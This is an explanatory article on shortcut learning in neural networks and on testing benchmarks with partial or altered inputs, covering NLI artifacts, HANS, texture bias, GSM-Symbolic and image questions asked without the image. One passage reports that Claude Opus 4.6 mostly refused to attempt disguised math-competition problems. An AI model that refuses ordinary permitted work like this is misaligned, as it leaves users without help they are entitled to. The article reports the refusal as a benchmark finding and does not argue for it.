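Neural networks tend to learn simple rules even when more complex ones would fit as well or better. Researchers call this simplicity bias. It is often useful, since a simple rule is less likely to overfit. It becomes a problem when the cue is simpler than the skill, because the network then tends to learn the cue, whereas a random choice among the rules that fit would sometimes find the intended one.

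In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested how strong the bias can be. They made artificial data in which each example was a list of numbers and belonged to one of two classes. A single cut-off on one of the numbers gave the right class 95% of the time. On each of the other numbers, the classes alternated in seven bands, so a rule needed six cut-offs to be right every time.

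The networks scored about 95% on the usual test. When the researchers randomised the simple number, the score fell to 50%, almost exactly what the invented grass detector would score. The networks could learn the complex rule, because they reached 100% when the researchers removed the simple number from the training data. When the simple number was present, they got at least 98% of the training examples right, presumably by memorising many of the exceptions instead of learning the bands.

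Shah and colleagues saw the same thing with images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. A 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck. Four standard networks classified these images perfectly, and putting in the wrong vehicles did not change their answers. Yet one of the four, when trained on the vehicles alone, told cars from trucks 95.4% of the time. The researchers also proved that training a small network with one layer of hidden units will almost certainly put far more weight on the simple feature than on an equally predictive complex one.

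What counts as simple depends on the whole training set-up, which Geirhos and colleagues divide into architecture, data, loss function and optimiser. Architecture can block a shortcut, as it would for a convolutional network shown the stars and moons, but it can also encourage one. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes research that found simplicity bias in untrained networks with random weights and traced it to activation functions, the operations that a network's units apply to their inputs.

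The data determine which cues are available and how prominent they are. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) found that networks first pick up the features that vary most across the training pictures. In its main example, networks had to tell low digits from high ones, and the digit's colour matched the right answer 90% of the time. Colour accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the pictures, which made it easy to find.

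The loss function is the number that training tries to reduce. Geirhos and colleagues note that the most common one for classification, cross-entropy, encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. Once grass gives the right answer for nearly every picture, little error remains from which the network could learn the shape of a cow. The optimiser is the procedure that adjusts the network to reduce the loss. When the adjustments are large, the network tends to learn simple patterns that many examples share. Small adjustments make it easier to learn complex patterns and to memorise individual examples.

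Later research suggests that Geirhos and colleagues go too far in concluding that neural networks always learn the easiest possible solution. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier demonstrations of this tendency used partly artificial data because nobody had a general definition of a "feature". *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returns to the digits and vehicles. It examines the strongest components of what networks have learned and reports that they can learn to attend to the vehicles after all.

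*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) found evidence of the same bias in a less artificial setting, using images in which the answer depends on texture. The networks relied on a few low-frequency components, which are gradual changes across the picture, although the many components that carry fine detail predicted the answer better. Without the low-frequency components, the networks could learn from the fine detail.

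The most precise qualification concerns the amount of data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest message from which someone who has the training pictures could reconstruct their labels. The message must describe the rule once, and then spend some extra bits on each picture to make up for the rule's mistakes. With *N* pictures, the total length is:

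length of the rule + *N* × average correction per picture

A short but unreliable rule is the better choice until *N* is large enough to justify a longer, more accurate one. In the cow example, correcting the grass rule takes about 0.29 bits per picture, and a perfect rule needs no correction. If the perfect rule takes 10,000 more bits to describe, it becomes the better choice after about 35,000 pictures. If the grass rule were right 99% of the time, that would take about 124,000 pictures. If it were never wrong, no amount of data would make the longer rule the better choice. Shah and colleagues created this situation with their digits and vehicles.

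Marty and colleagues tested this by training networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was low or high. When colour was an easy but unreliable cue, networks trained on little data used colour, and networks trained on more data used the digit's shape. In the second part of the experiment, the researchers added small watermarks that helped to predict the label but came in many patterns, which a network would have to memorize. This time, more data led networks to switch from shape to the watermarks, which would be no help on pictures from a new source. Hospital markings on X-rays, which a later section discusses, may be a naturally occurring equivalent.

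Across their experiments, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. That is impressive, but the researchers had designed the cues to be separable, and cues in real photographs or text seldom are. Nguyen (2026) observes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that predictions about deep learning usually hold only in closely related settings. The theory gives good reason to expect shortcuts, but testers cannot yet use it to predict which one a large language model will have learned.

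### Is a shortcut a mistake?

One might object that a network is not making a mistake when it uses a predictive cue. The best evidence for this view is in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019). An adversarial example is an input that has been changed, often too slightly for people to notice, so that a network gives a wrong answer. Ilyas and colleagues argued that these changes alter real patterns in the data that help to predict the right label but that people do not use. Many researchers had previously regarded such errors as flukes of training.

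They tested this with a training set that looks completely mislabelled. They took a picture of a dog, for example, picked a class at random, such as "cat", and changed the picture very slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat. They then labelled it "cat", though a person would still see a dog. They did this to every picture, trained a new network on the result, and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

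The new network got 63.3% right on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and 87.9% on a restricted version of ImageNet. Networks trained in the normal way scored 95.3% and 96.6%. If the tiny changes had been meaningless, the new network should have done no better than chance. In a harder version, the researchers gave all the dogs the same wrong label, so what a person would see in the picture consistently pointed to the wrong class. The network still scored 43.7% and 64.4%. It must have learned patterns that also occur in ordinary pictures.

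Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some adversarial examples that do not use predictive patterns. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of one trained model. People can also sometimes perceive the patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses an experiment in which people guessed well above chance which labels a computer would give to adversarial images. Neither finding undermines the main result, because the new networks could not have done so well on ordinary pictures without learning something real about them.

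The objection is therefore right about the network. Training rewards a network no more for using ears and tails than for using any other pattern that predicts the label equally well, which is why Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial vulnerability a "human-centric" phenomenon. A "shortcut" is a learned rule that does not match people's purposes, and it need not involve any error in learning.

The mismatch still matters to anyone who wants to use the network. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network that diagnosed skin lesions and relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink was a good predictor because it recorded an expert's opinion. But such a network is meant to help form that opinion, and a patient whom no doctor has examined has no ink marks. A high score on pictures with ink marks would accurately measure performance on such pictures,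 but it would be poor evidence that the network could diagnose patients without them.

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that developers who want networks to use the features people use will have to build that preference into training. One way is adversarial training, in which the network must give the right answer even after the most damaging small change to each picture. This discourages it from using fragile patterns, but those patterns also help on the usual test, so a network may score lower there while moving closer to the intended skill.

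## Tests with part of the question removed

Pfungst exposed Clever Hans by removing the cue and leaving the question intact. In a partial-input test, the tester instead removes the part of the question that the skill requires and measures how much of the score remains. The tester doesn't need to know in advance what the cue is.

*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the usual method. Researchers keep only one part of the input in every training and test example, train a model from scratch on that part, and test it. If the model scores well, that part must contain clues to the answer. Researchers can also give incomplete examples to a model trained on complete ones, but the result then depends on that model as well as on the dataset.

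### Guessing the label from one sentence

Much of the evidence comes from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The system reads a premise, such as "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock", and a second sentence, the hypothesis. It labels the hypothesis an entailment if the premise makes it definitely true, a contradiction if the premise makes it definitely false, and neutral otherwise. Here, "There are at least three people on a loading dock" is an entailment. The claim that the woman is selling the sticks to support her family is neutral, and the claim that she is not taking money for any of them is a contradiction.

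In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on hypotheses alone. It gave the right label for 67% of the test pairs in SNLI, a large NLI dataset, although a system should have little to go on without the premise. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 34%. On MultiNLI (MNLI), a later dataset with more varied texts, the classifier scored about 53%, against 35% for the most common label.

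The cues came from how people wrote the data. Crowd workers saw a premise and had to write one hypothesis for each label, and many took shortcuts. To contradict a premise, they often used a negative word such as "nobody", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which conflicts with almost any activity. To write an entailment, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". The instructions probably encouraged this, since their example turned two dogs running through a field into animals outdoors. Both "animal" and "outdoors" became strong cues for entailment.

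Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues reported the same weakness at about the same time in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018). Their hypothesis-only model did clearly better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten NLI datasets. In the SNLI sentences they examined, all 52 hypotheses containing "Nobody" were contradictions. But on another dataset, the model seemed to be using knowledge of the world. It correctly accepted that some experts were "sentient" during an event, and correctly rejected the same claim about a campaign. Poliak and colleagues distinguish this kind of success from spotting "Nobody", because knowing what experts and campaigns are is part of understanding language, even if it is not inference from a premise.

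### What a model could do and what it does

Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test pairs into "easy" ones, which their hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, and "hard" ones, which it had not. The best of three leading NLI models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on the cues. The drop supports this, but a model that used exactly the classifier's rule would have scored zero on the hard pairs. The best model scored 72.7%, so it was also using something else, most likely the premise.

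In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this with pairs that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-matching model had labelled correctly. They rewrote only the premise, so that the right label changed. For example, one hypothesis was that a little girl was riding her ox in a desert. It contradicted the original premise, in which she was walking the ox in a green field, but followed from the new one, in which the ox was carrying her through the Sahara. A model that looked only at the hypothesis would have given both versions the same label.

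Srikanth and Rudinger edited 300 SNLI pairs in this way and 300 items from a related task, then tested RoBERTa, a language model they had trained on the original data with all its cues. It got between 75% and 90% right for seven of the eight kinds of label change, but only 42% for neutral pairs that became entailments. So the model had mostly learned to use the premise, although it could often have succeeded on its training data without it. They conclude that a high partial-input score is a warning that models *might* be ignoring the missing part. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), which covers more tasks and datasets, found that models trained on complete inputs do sometimes rely on such cues, depending on the task and the data.

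A low partial-input score can also mislead. Feng and colleagues made an artificial version of SNLI with one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis. Neither code word predicted the label alone, but the two together determined it. A model that saw only one sentence could do no better than chance, while a model that saw both could get every label right without understanding either sentence.

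Something similar happens in the real data. A model that saw only the hypothesis scored 70.1% on SNLI. When Feng and colleagues added just the last noun of the premise, it scored 74.6%, solving about 15% of the pairs it had got wrong. In one pair, the hypothesis was that a young boy was crying, and the added noun was "camera". The model correctly answered "contradiction", probably because people near cameras in the training sentences tend to be smiling. A dataset can therefore pass a hypothesis-only test and still contain cues that involve both sentences. Word overlap between the two sentences, the target of the HANS test in the next section, is another such cue.

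### Sentences without nouns

Testers can also remove particular kinds of word from both sentences. In *NLI Data Sanity Check*, Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021) removed every noun from MNLI, so that "The third plant was a different type from the first two" became "The third was a different from the first two". BERT, trained on complete sentences, still labelled 69.8% of the pairs correctly, compared with 83.7% when the nouns were included.

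Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) asked in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* whether large language models would do the same, and why. A model might recognise an MNLI pair it had seen in training, even with the nouns missing, or it might use cues that remain, such as "not" and "never". They tested eight language models and some smaller ones trained specifically on NLI.

Models differ in how well they do on complete questions, and anyone can get a third of three-way labels right by guessing. The researchers therefore measured the share of above-chance performance that each model retained:

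*R* = 100 × (score after removal − chance) / (normal score − chance)

RoBERTa scored 87.8% on complete MNLI pairs and 72.8% with the nouns removed. Chance is 33.3%, so its *R* is 100 × (72.8 − 33.3)/(87.8 − 33.3), or about 72%. Dividing 72.8 by 87.8 would give 83%, which is too high because it counts lucky guesses as retained skill.

With the nouns removed, every system that answered directly kept 36–72% of its above-chance performance on MNLI. RoBERTa kept 72%, and the language models kept 36–70%. On another dataset, ANLI, these systems kept only 14–29%. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) introduced ANLI, for which people wrote hypotheses over three rounds that were meant to make a strong model choose the wrong label. This makes easy cues less useful. Model size made little difference on MNLI, where the versions of OLMo 3 with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters kept 68% and 70%.

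Some of the lost accuracy came from several models favouring one answer when words were removed, and had little to do with lost information. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, gave the same label to 87% of the MNLI pairs without nouns, up from 52%. Its raw accuracy gives an *R* of 22%, but this rises to 49% after subtracting each answer's average score, which cancels out a constant preference. A poor score on damaged questions can therefore understate what a model can still work out. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis could not make this correction for Mistral Large 3, so its figure of 36%, the lowest for MNLI, may be too low.

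Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, was the exception to the pattern. It kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, while every other system kept clearly more on MNLI. This is one model, tested on 400 items per task without the correction for favoured answers, so it is too early to say that reasoning models in general behave differently.

### Memory or cues?

MNLI is old and widely copied, so models may have seen its items in training. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis checked for this by hiding a word in each item and asking a model to fill it in, measuring how well a model predicted an item's rarest words, and searching OLMo's public training data for exact matches. The search found 72% of the premises in ANLI's first round but only 21% of those in MNLI. It rarely found long hypotheses from either dataset. If familiarity with the text had protected the scores, ANLI's should have held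 up better than MNLI's, but they held up worse.

They also compared items whose premises their search had found with items whose premises it had not. Seven of the 80 comparisons showed a clear difference, where about four would be expected by chance, and the differences went in both directions. This is evidence against memorisation as the main explanation, but it does not rule it out, because the search could not detect paraphrased copies and the training data of most of the other models are not public.

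The evidence for cues on MNLI itself was mixed. The three language models whose accuracy fell least when the nouns were removed lost less accuracy on pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier could label than on other pairs. GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on the pairs the classifier could label than on the others.

For a cleaner test, the researchers made new questions. They took premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026 and had two other language models write hypotheses in two styles, one following MNLI's instructions and examples and the other avoiding its best-known cues. Volunteers labelled the pairs, and the researchers kept those on which the volunteers agreed with the intended label. This left 168 pairs in MNLI's style and 148 that avoided those cues, along with 52 made from successive versions of Wikipedia articles, or 368 in total. The two styles used the same pool of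 premises, whereas MNLI and ANLI take their texts from different sources, which weakens a comparison between them.

The table gives the range of *R* across the language models. All eight took the test without nouns, and all but Grok 4.7 took the one with only nouns and verbs.

| New pairs | Nouns removed | Only nouns and verbs left |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI style | 50–75% | 42–59% |
| Cue-free | 37–57% | 62–74% |

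When nouns were removed, every model kept more of its performance on the MNLI-style pairs than on the cue-free pairs, although none could have seen the MNLI-style pairs before. When only nouns and verbs were left, which removed function words such as "not" and "no", every model tested kept more of its performance on the cue-free pairs. Memorisation cannot explain either result, but cues in the function words explain both, since 39% of the MNLI-style contradictions contained a negative word and none of the cue-free ones did. The two styles also differed in other ways, such as length, so the cues may not account for the whole gap.

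All eight models correctly labelled 93–98% of the complete cue-free pairs. These pairs were fairly easy, and a single volunteer had labelled most of them, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Still, the models could draw inferences without the usual cues, even though they could also label many MNLI pairs with the nouns removed. Anyone judging them by the noun test alone would have underrated them.

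Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore treat such tests mainly as a way to learn what a benchmark can distinguish. Using cues and drawing inferences lead to the same answer on many MNLI pairs, so a high MNLI score is weak evidence that a model does either. Removing the nouns shows how many points a model can score without them, but not how it scored those points when the nouns were there.

### When knowledge replaces the evidence

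A model may also do well on an incomplete question because it already knows the answer. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis showed this with 1,519 yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark that supplies passages of evidence with each question. They measured how often a model scored "yes" higher on a question whose answer was yes than on one whose answer was no, where chance is 50%. Without the passages, five models kept 64–89% of their above-chance performance. By the same measure, the models kept 26–51% on MNLI without the premise.

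The wording of the questions did not seem to reveal the answers. A simple classifier that saw only the questions scored 64.5% on recent test sets, slightly worse than always giving the more common answer. Keeping only the nouns and verbs of the passages also lowered scores only slightly, unlike on MNLI. The models most likely already knew the biomedical facts. A high score is therefore reasonable evidence that a model can answer biomedical questions, but poor evidence that it can read a new study and report the study's findings.

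Answering correctly with part of the question removed can take considerable skill. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave twelve language models only the answer options from multiple-choice questions. All scored well above chance, and GPT-5 got 56% right on a set of school science questions. The researchers then read the reasoning that some of the models had written.

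Some of the reasoning was crude. One model chose "car engine" because the other options, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, all belong in a kitchen. The missing question was about demonstrating a reaction that gives off heat. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the bottle. More often, the models recalled relevant facts, ruled out false statements or tried to work out the missing question. When a model guessed the missing science question, its guess matched the real one in 83% of the cases it then answered correctly and 9% of those it answered wrongly. Written reasoning does not always accurately show how a model reached its answer, as a later section discusses, but these guesses were too accurate to be explained by a quirk of the options.

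### Image questions without the image

One partial-input test is to ask questions about pictures without showing the pictures. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mirage* with four leading models and six benchmarks of questions about images or videos. Without the pictures, the models kept on average 70–80% of their usual accuracy. They often described details of images they had not been given.

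In one test, the researchers trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the leading image models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had clearly not learned to read X-rays, so it must have relied on patterns in the questions and answer options.

The 70–80% figure does not correct for guessing. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does, using the same correction as *R*. On two image benchmarks, a model kept 83% and 85% of its raw accuracy without the images, but 27% and 66% of its above-chance accuracy. The correction lowers one of Asadi and colleagues' results less. On MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with the images and 43.8% without, so it kept 71% of its raw accuracy. If each question has five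 options, chance is 20% and it kept 57% of its above-chance accuracy.

The wording of the prompt also affected scores. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tested. They suspect that the model uses more of the hidden patterns when it proceeds as if an image were there, though they did not examine its internal workings. Benchmark designers often ask models to guess to find questions that can be answered without the image, and this result suggests that this method will miss some of them.

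It is hard to remove only the compromised questions. Asadi and colleagues discarded every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which removed 77% of MicroVQA. But three models guessing at random among five options would remove about 49%, so many of the discarded questions may have needed the image. On the remaining questions, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, which is below chance. Like the grass detector on reversed backgrounds, it may have been following cues that now pointed to wrong answers, because the filter had kept only questions it got wrong from the text alone. Asadi and colleagues say that scores on the filtered questions are useful only for comparing the models used in the filtering, and they do not claim that models never use images.

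Not all image benchmarks have this weakness. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) describes one in which researchers generated the questions from the images. Models scored 34 to 61 percentage points lower without the image, even on the easiest version of the questions.

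## Tests with the question altered

A partial-input test doesn't show how a system answers the complete question. A tester can instead give the system a complete question, altered so that the shortcut and the intended skill lead to different answers. Srikanth and Rudinger did this by rewriting premises.

The tester can change the right answer and keep the cue, for example by putting a horse in the cow's meadow, or keep the right answer and change the cue, for example by moving the cow to a beach. A grass detector gets both pictures wrong and a good animal recogniser gets both right, so a right answer on either picture has a much higher likelihood ratio than a right answer about a cow on grass. Brightening the cow's meadow would not distinguish the two systems, because both would still answer "cow".

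Geirhos and colleagues set three conditions for a good shifted test. The test data must clearly differ from the training data, whether or not people can see the difference. The test must have a well-defined intended solution, which rules out showing white noise to a network trained on photographs, since no answer would be right. Most current models should also struggle with the test. Because a difference between two datasets can be hard to spot, they suggest training a classifier to tell the datasets apart, which it can do only if they differ.

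The demand that models struggle with a test is advice about where to spend effort, because most conceivable shifted tests are uninteresting. Passing a test can still be good evidence of the skill even if every model passes it, and a tester who keeps only the questions that models fail will make failure look more common than it is. The demand also means that researchers have to keep replacing their tests. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common-sense reasoning that researchers designed to avoid shortcuts. When language models began to do suspiciously well on it, researchers looked more closely and found more shortcuts than its designers had foreseen.

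### Word overlap, texture and a coin

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) starts from a guess about how models might be getting high scores on MNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs from the previous section. A model could answer "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. Among the MNLI training pairs with this kind of overlap, 2,158 fit the rule and 261 go against it, so the rule gives the right answer for about 89% of them. But it fails on a pair such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor", where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first.

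The researchers used templates to write 30,000 pairs with complete overlap, and called the set HANS. The overlap rule gives the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the rest. Four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, were almost always right where the rule worked, but most of their scores were below 10% where it failed, although guessing would have given 50%. The grass detector's score on reversed backgrounds similarly fell below chance.

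The scores show that the models were not using grammar to work out who paid whom. They do not prove that the models used word overlap, because a model that answered "entailment" to any unfamiliar sentence would have scored the same. The models did much better after extra training on pairs built like those in HANS, which suggests that they could learn the distinction but that MNLI had rarely required it.

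In *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together* (2020), McCoy, Min and Linzen then trained 100 copies of BERT that differed only in their random seeds. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, but their scores on HANS pairs that swapped the subject and object ranged from 0% to 66.2%. D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in their image networks.

A tester can also make a cue useless without reversing it. Geirhos and colleagues describe a dataset of everyday arguments on which BERT could beat chance just by detecting words such as "not". When researchers removed this and similar patterns from the data, BERT's accuracy fell to chance. This result is weaker evidence about which rule a model has learned than the HANS scores, which were far below chance.

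Cue-conflict images apply the same idea to vision by combining the shape of one object with the texture of another. For *ImageNet-trained CNNs Are Biased Towards Texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019) used software to make 1,200 such images from 16 categories and showed them to people and networks. A standard network classified one image, a cat with the skin of an elephant, as an elephant. Among answers that named either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 96% of the time, while the network ResNet-50 chose it 22% of the time.

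The researchers then trained ResNet-50 on repainted photographs whose textures were unrelated to the object. After this training, it chose the shape 81% of the time. The network's design therefore allowed it to learn shapes, but texture had been an easier way to get the right label in ordinary photographs.

A conflict test shows which cue a network follows when two cues disagree, but the network might use both when they agree. Burgert and colleagues (2025) made this objection in *ImageNet-trained CNNs Are Not Biased Towards Texture*. They instead weakened one cue at a time, and concluded that such networks depend mostly on local shapes, such as small pieces of outline. On either account, the networks use an object's overall shape much less than people do.

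The third classic example comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the end.

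The agent still jumped over the obstacles and avoided the monsters, so it had kept most of the skills that the game requires, but it had learned to head for the end of the level instead of the coin. Somebody had to watch it play to discover this, because its reward alone would not have distinguished it from a clumsy agent that missed the coin by falling into a pit. Moving the coin in 2% of the training levels made the mistake much less common, presumably because "get the coin" and "reach the end" no longer earned the same reward.

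### Word problems with new numbers

Language models raise a further problem, contamination, in which test questions appear in the training data. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tried to check for this with *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a well-known set of grade-school word problems, into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. Filling in each template 50 times gave 5,000 new questions that needed the same steps as the originals. All 25 models they tested tended to do worse on the new questions, and the researchers concluded that the models were not really reasoning.

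Another version of the test added a clause that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. For example, a question about how many kiwis someone had picked might mention that five were rather small, and models would subtract the five. Accuracy fell by up to 65%, and by 17.5% for OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason before answering.

The finding about names and numbers has not held up well. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the same models, using a statistical method that does not treat 50 versions of one question as 50 independent questions. Only 8 models had a statistically significant change in accuracy. The altered questions also contained larger numbers than the originals, which Mirzadeh and colleagues had denied. Adjusting for the larger numbers removed the effect in half of the remaining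 cases.

Długosz and colleagues then gave the eight affected models four other kinds of prompt. Two used worked examples with different wording, and two had the model write a short computer program so that it did not have to do the arithmetic itself. For five of the eight models, the difference was no longer significant with any of the four prompts. These five models apparently had trouble with something about the original prompt, which is very different from being unable to reason.

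A result that is not significant does not show that a model was unaffected. With only 100 original questions, a model that gets 90% right has a standard error of up to three percentage points, so the test could easily miss a small drop. The fact that all 25 models did worse is weaker evidence against chance than it seems, because they all answered the same questions, and one flaw in those questions, such as larger numbers, could have lowered all their scores. Długosz and colleagues did not retest the irrelevant clauses, where the drops were much bigger.

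Some later tests are less clear because they use GSM-Symbolic's harder versions, which add one or two steps to each solution. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) ran newer models on the benchmark, including these versions, and reports that all the models lost accuracy. We would expect anybody to do worse on longer problems, so a drop on these versions is little evidence of shortcuts.

Newer models handle superficial changes better. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) altered the same 100 problems in seven ways, each by increasing amounts. The stronger models mostly handled changes in format and wording. They failed more often when they should have declined to answer, especially when a question had an impossible premise.

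*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) used harder problems, from a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, and disguised the text in 13 ways. GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Models with openly available weights lost far more, and some, including Qwen3, scored zero on certain versions. The study attributes these larger losses to overfitting to the usual layout of problems. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but it mostly refused to attempt the disguised problems, so the drop does not show a severe weakness in reasoning.

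### Familiar documents with invented names

A model can often answer a question about a document from what it learned in training, as with the biomedical questions in the previous section. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) kept the documents but changed the facts in them.

In one study, researchers took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo programme, and prepared 12 questions about each. They then made ten altered versions of each introduction by replacing the people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones. The replacements followed rules so that the text still made sense. For example, if an article mentioned fourteen casualties, nine injured and five dead, the new numbers also had to add up. An AI model drafted the questions and rules, but people had to correct nearly half of the questions and answers, and spent about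 two hours on each document.

All nine models did worse with the invented documents, by 1.3 to 5.3 percentage points over all questions. The drop of up to 15.7% given in the abstract is one model's result on one kind of question. The table shows five of the models, and its last two columns cover only questions whose answer changed with the names and numbers. Reasoning questions required an inference, such as arithmetic or comparing dates, while the answer to a lookup question was stated in the document.

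| Model | Score, real documents | Score, invented documents | Drop on reasoning questions | Drop on lookup questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7% | 92.3% | 7.8 points | 3.1 points |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 93.7% | 90.3% | 8.0 points | 7.8 points |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 91.8% | 88.8% | 6.6 points | 5.0 points |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 80.9% | 75.6% | 8.1 points | 9.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% | 76.9% | 6.6 points | 1.9 points |

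A small drop in score can matter when a model rarely makes mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost only 3.4 points overall, but its error rate rose from 4.3% to 7.7%. Longer reasoning did not clearly help. OLMo 3 7B Think scored higher on both kinds of document than a version of the model that answers directly, but the gap between its two scores was larger.

These results are good evidence that familiarity helps, but they don't show that it helps with reasoning in particular. Two of the five models in the table lost about as much, or more, on questions where they only had to find the answer and copy it. Perhaps models are just more likely to make mistakes with names they have never seen.

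Tighidet and colleagues also tested a stronger claim, that models skip the reasoning and recall the answer from memory. If so, a model that answers wrongly about an invented document should often give the answer that is true in the real world. Only 1.0–3.2% of the wrong answers to reasoning questions matched the real-world answer. The researchers conclude that simple recall is not the main problem.

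That conclusion is sound for the invented documents but less certain for the real ones, because a model could recall facts about Apollo when it sees the name and work from the text when it doesn't. The researchers got a more revealing result when they replaced only some of the details. Accuracy fell until about half were invented, then partly recovered as the rest were replaced. If unfamiliar names were the only problem, accuracy should have kept falling. Most likely, the remaining real names led models to recall facts that conflicted with the text.

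### Correct definitions, wrong examples

Another way to alter a question is to ask about the same concept differently. Mancoridis and colleagues did this in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), which examines why exams made for people might not work for language models.

An exam can be short because people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways. Suppose people only ever went wrong about prime numbers by counting 1 as prime, or by counting every odd number above 1 as prime. Then anybody who could correctly say whether 1 is prime and whether 9 is prime would understand the concept. Those two questions would form what the study calls a keystone set, which is a smallest set of questions that nobody with a human misunderstanding of the concept could answer entirely correctly.

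If a model answers the whole keystone set correctly but gets another question about the concept wrong, that question is called a potemkin. For example, if a model said that neither 1 nor 9 is prime but then called 15 prime, the question about 15 would be a potemkin. By assumption, no person would give that combination of answers. The name refers to the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

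Researchers used definitions as a first test of whether seven models, including GPT-4o, understood 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to recognise examples, write their own, and edit a text so that it did or did not fit the concept. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled in a missing word with one that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that it didn't rhyme.

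Among concepts that a model had defined correctly, the potemkin rate was 0.55 for recognising examples and 0.40 for each of the other two tasks. Random guessing between yes and no would score 1, so a rate of 0.55 means the models were wrong about 27% of the time. That is a lot for concepts they had just defined. How surprising it is depends on how often people who can define a concept misjudge examples of it, and literary devices and psychological biases have many borderline cases.

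The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But even if they failed much less often, a correct definition would be weaker evidence of understanding than it is from a student. A model that gets examples wrong may still understand something. GPT-4o could recognise that its own rhyme was bad, so it had some of the skill but failed to use it when writing.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

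*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a new benchmark from Google on the same gap between having an ability and using it every time. The benchmark has 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

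The questions come in 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variants that change its wording, objects or layout, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. The researchers scored 18 models in several ways. The ordinary score is the share of questions a model gets right on a single try. A stricter score counts a family only if the model gets all four questions right on each of four tries, for a total of 16 right answers.

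The five best models scored 96–98% on a single try but averaged 86% on the stricter score, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score. All five scored 100% when they needed only one success in four tries, so each model solved every family at least once.

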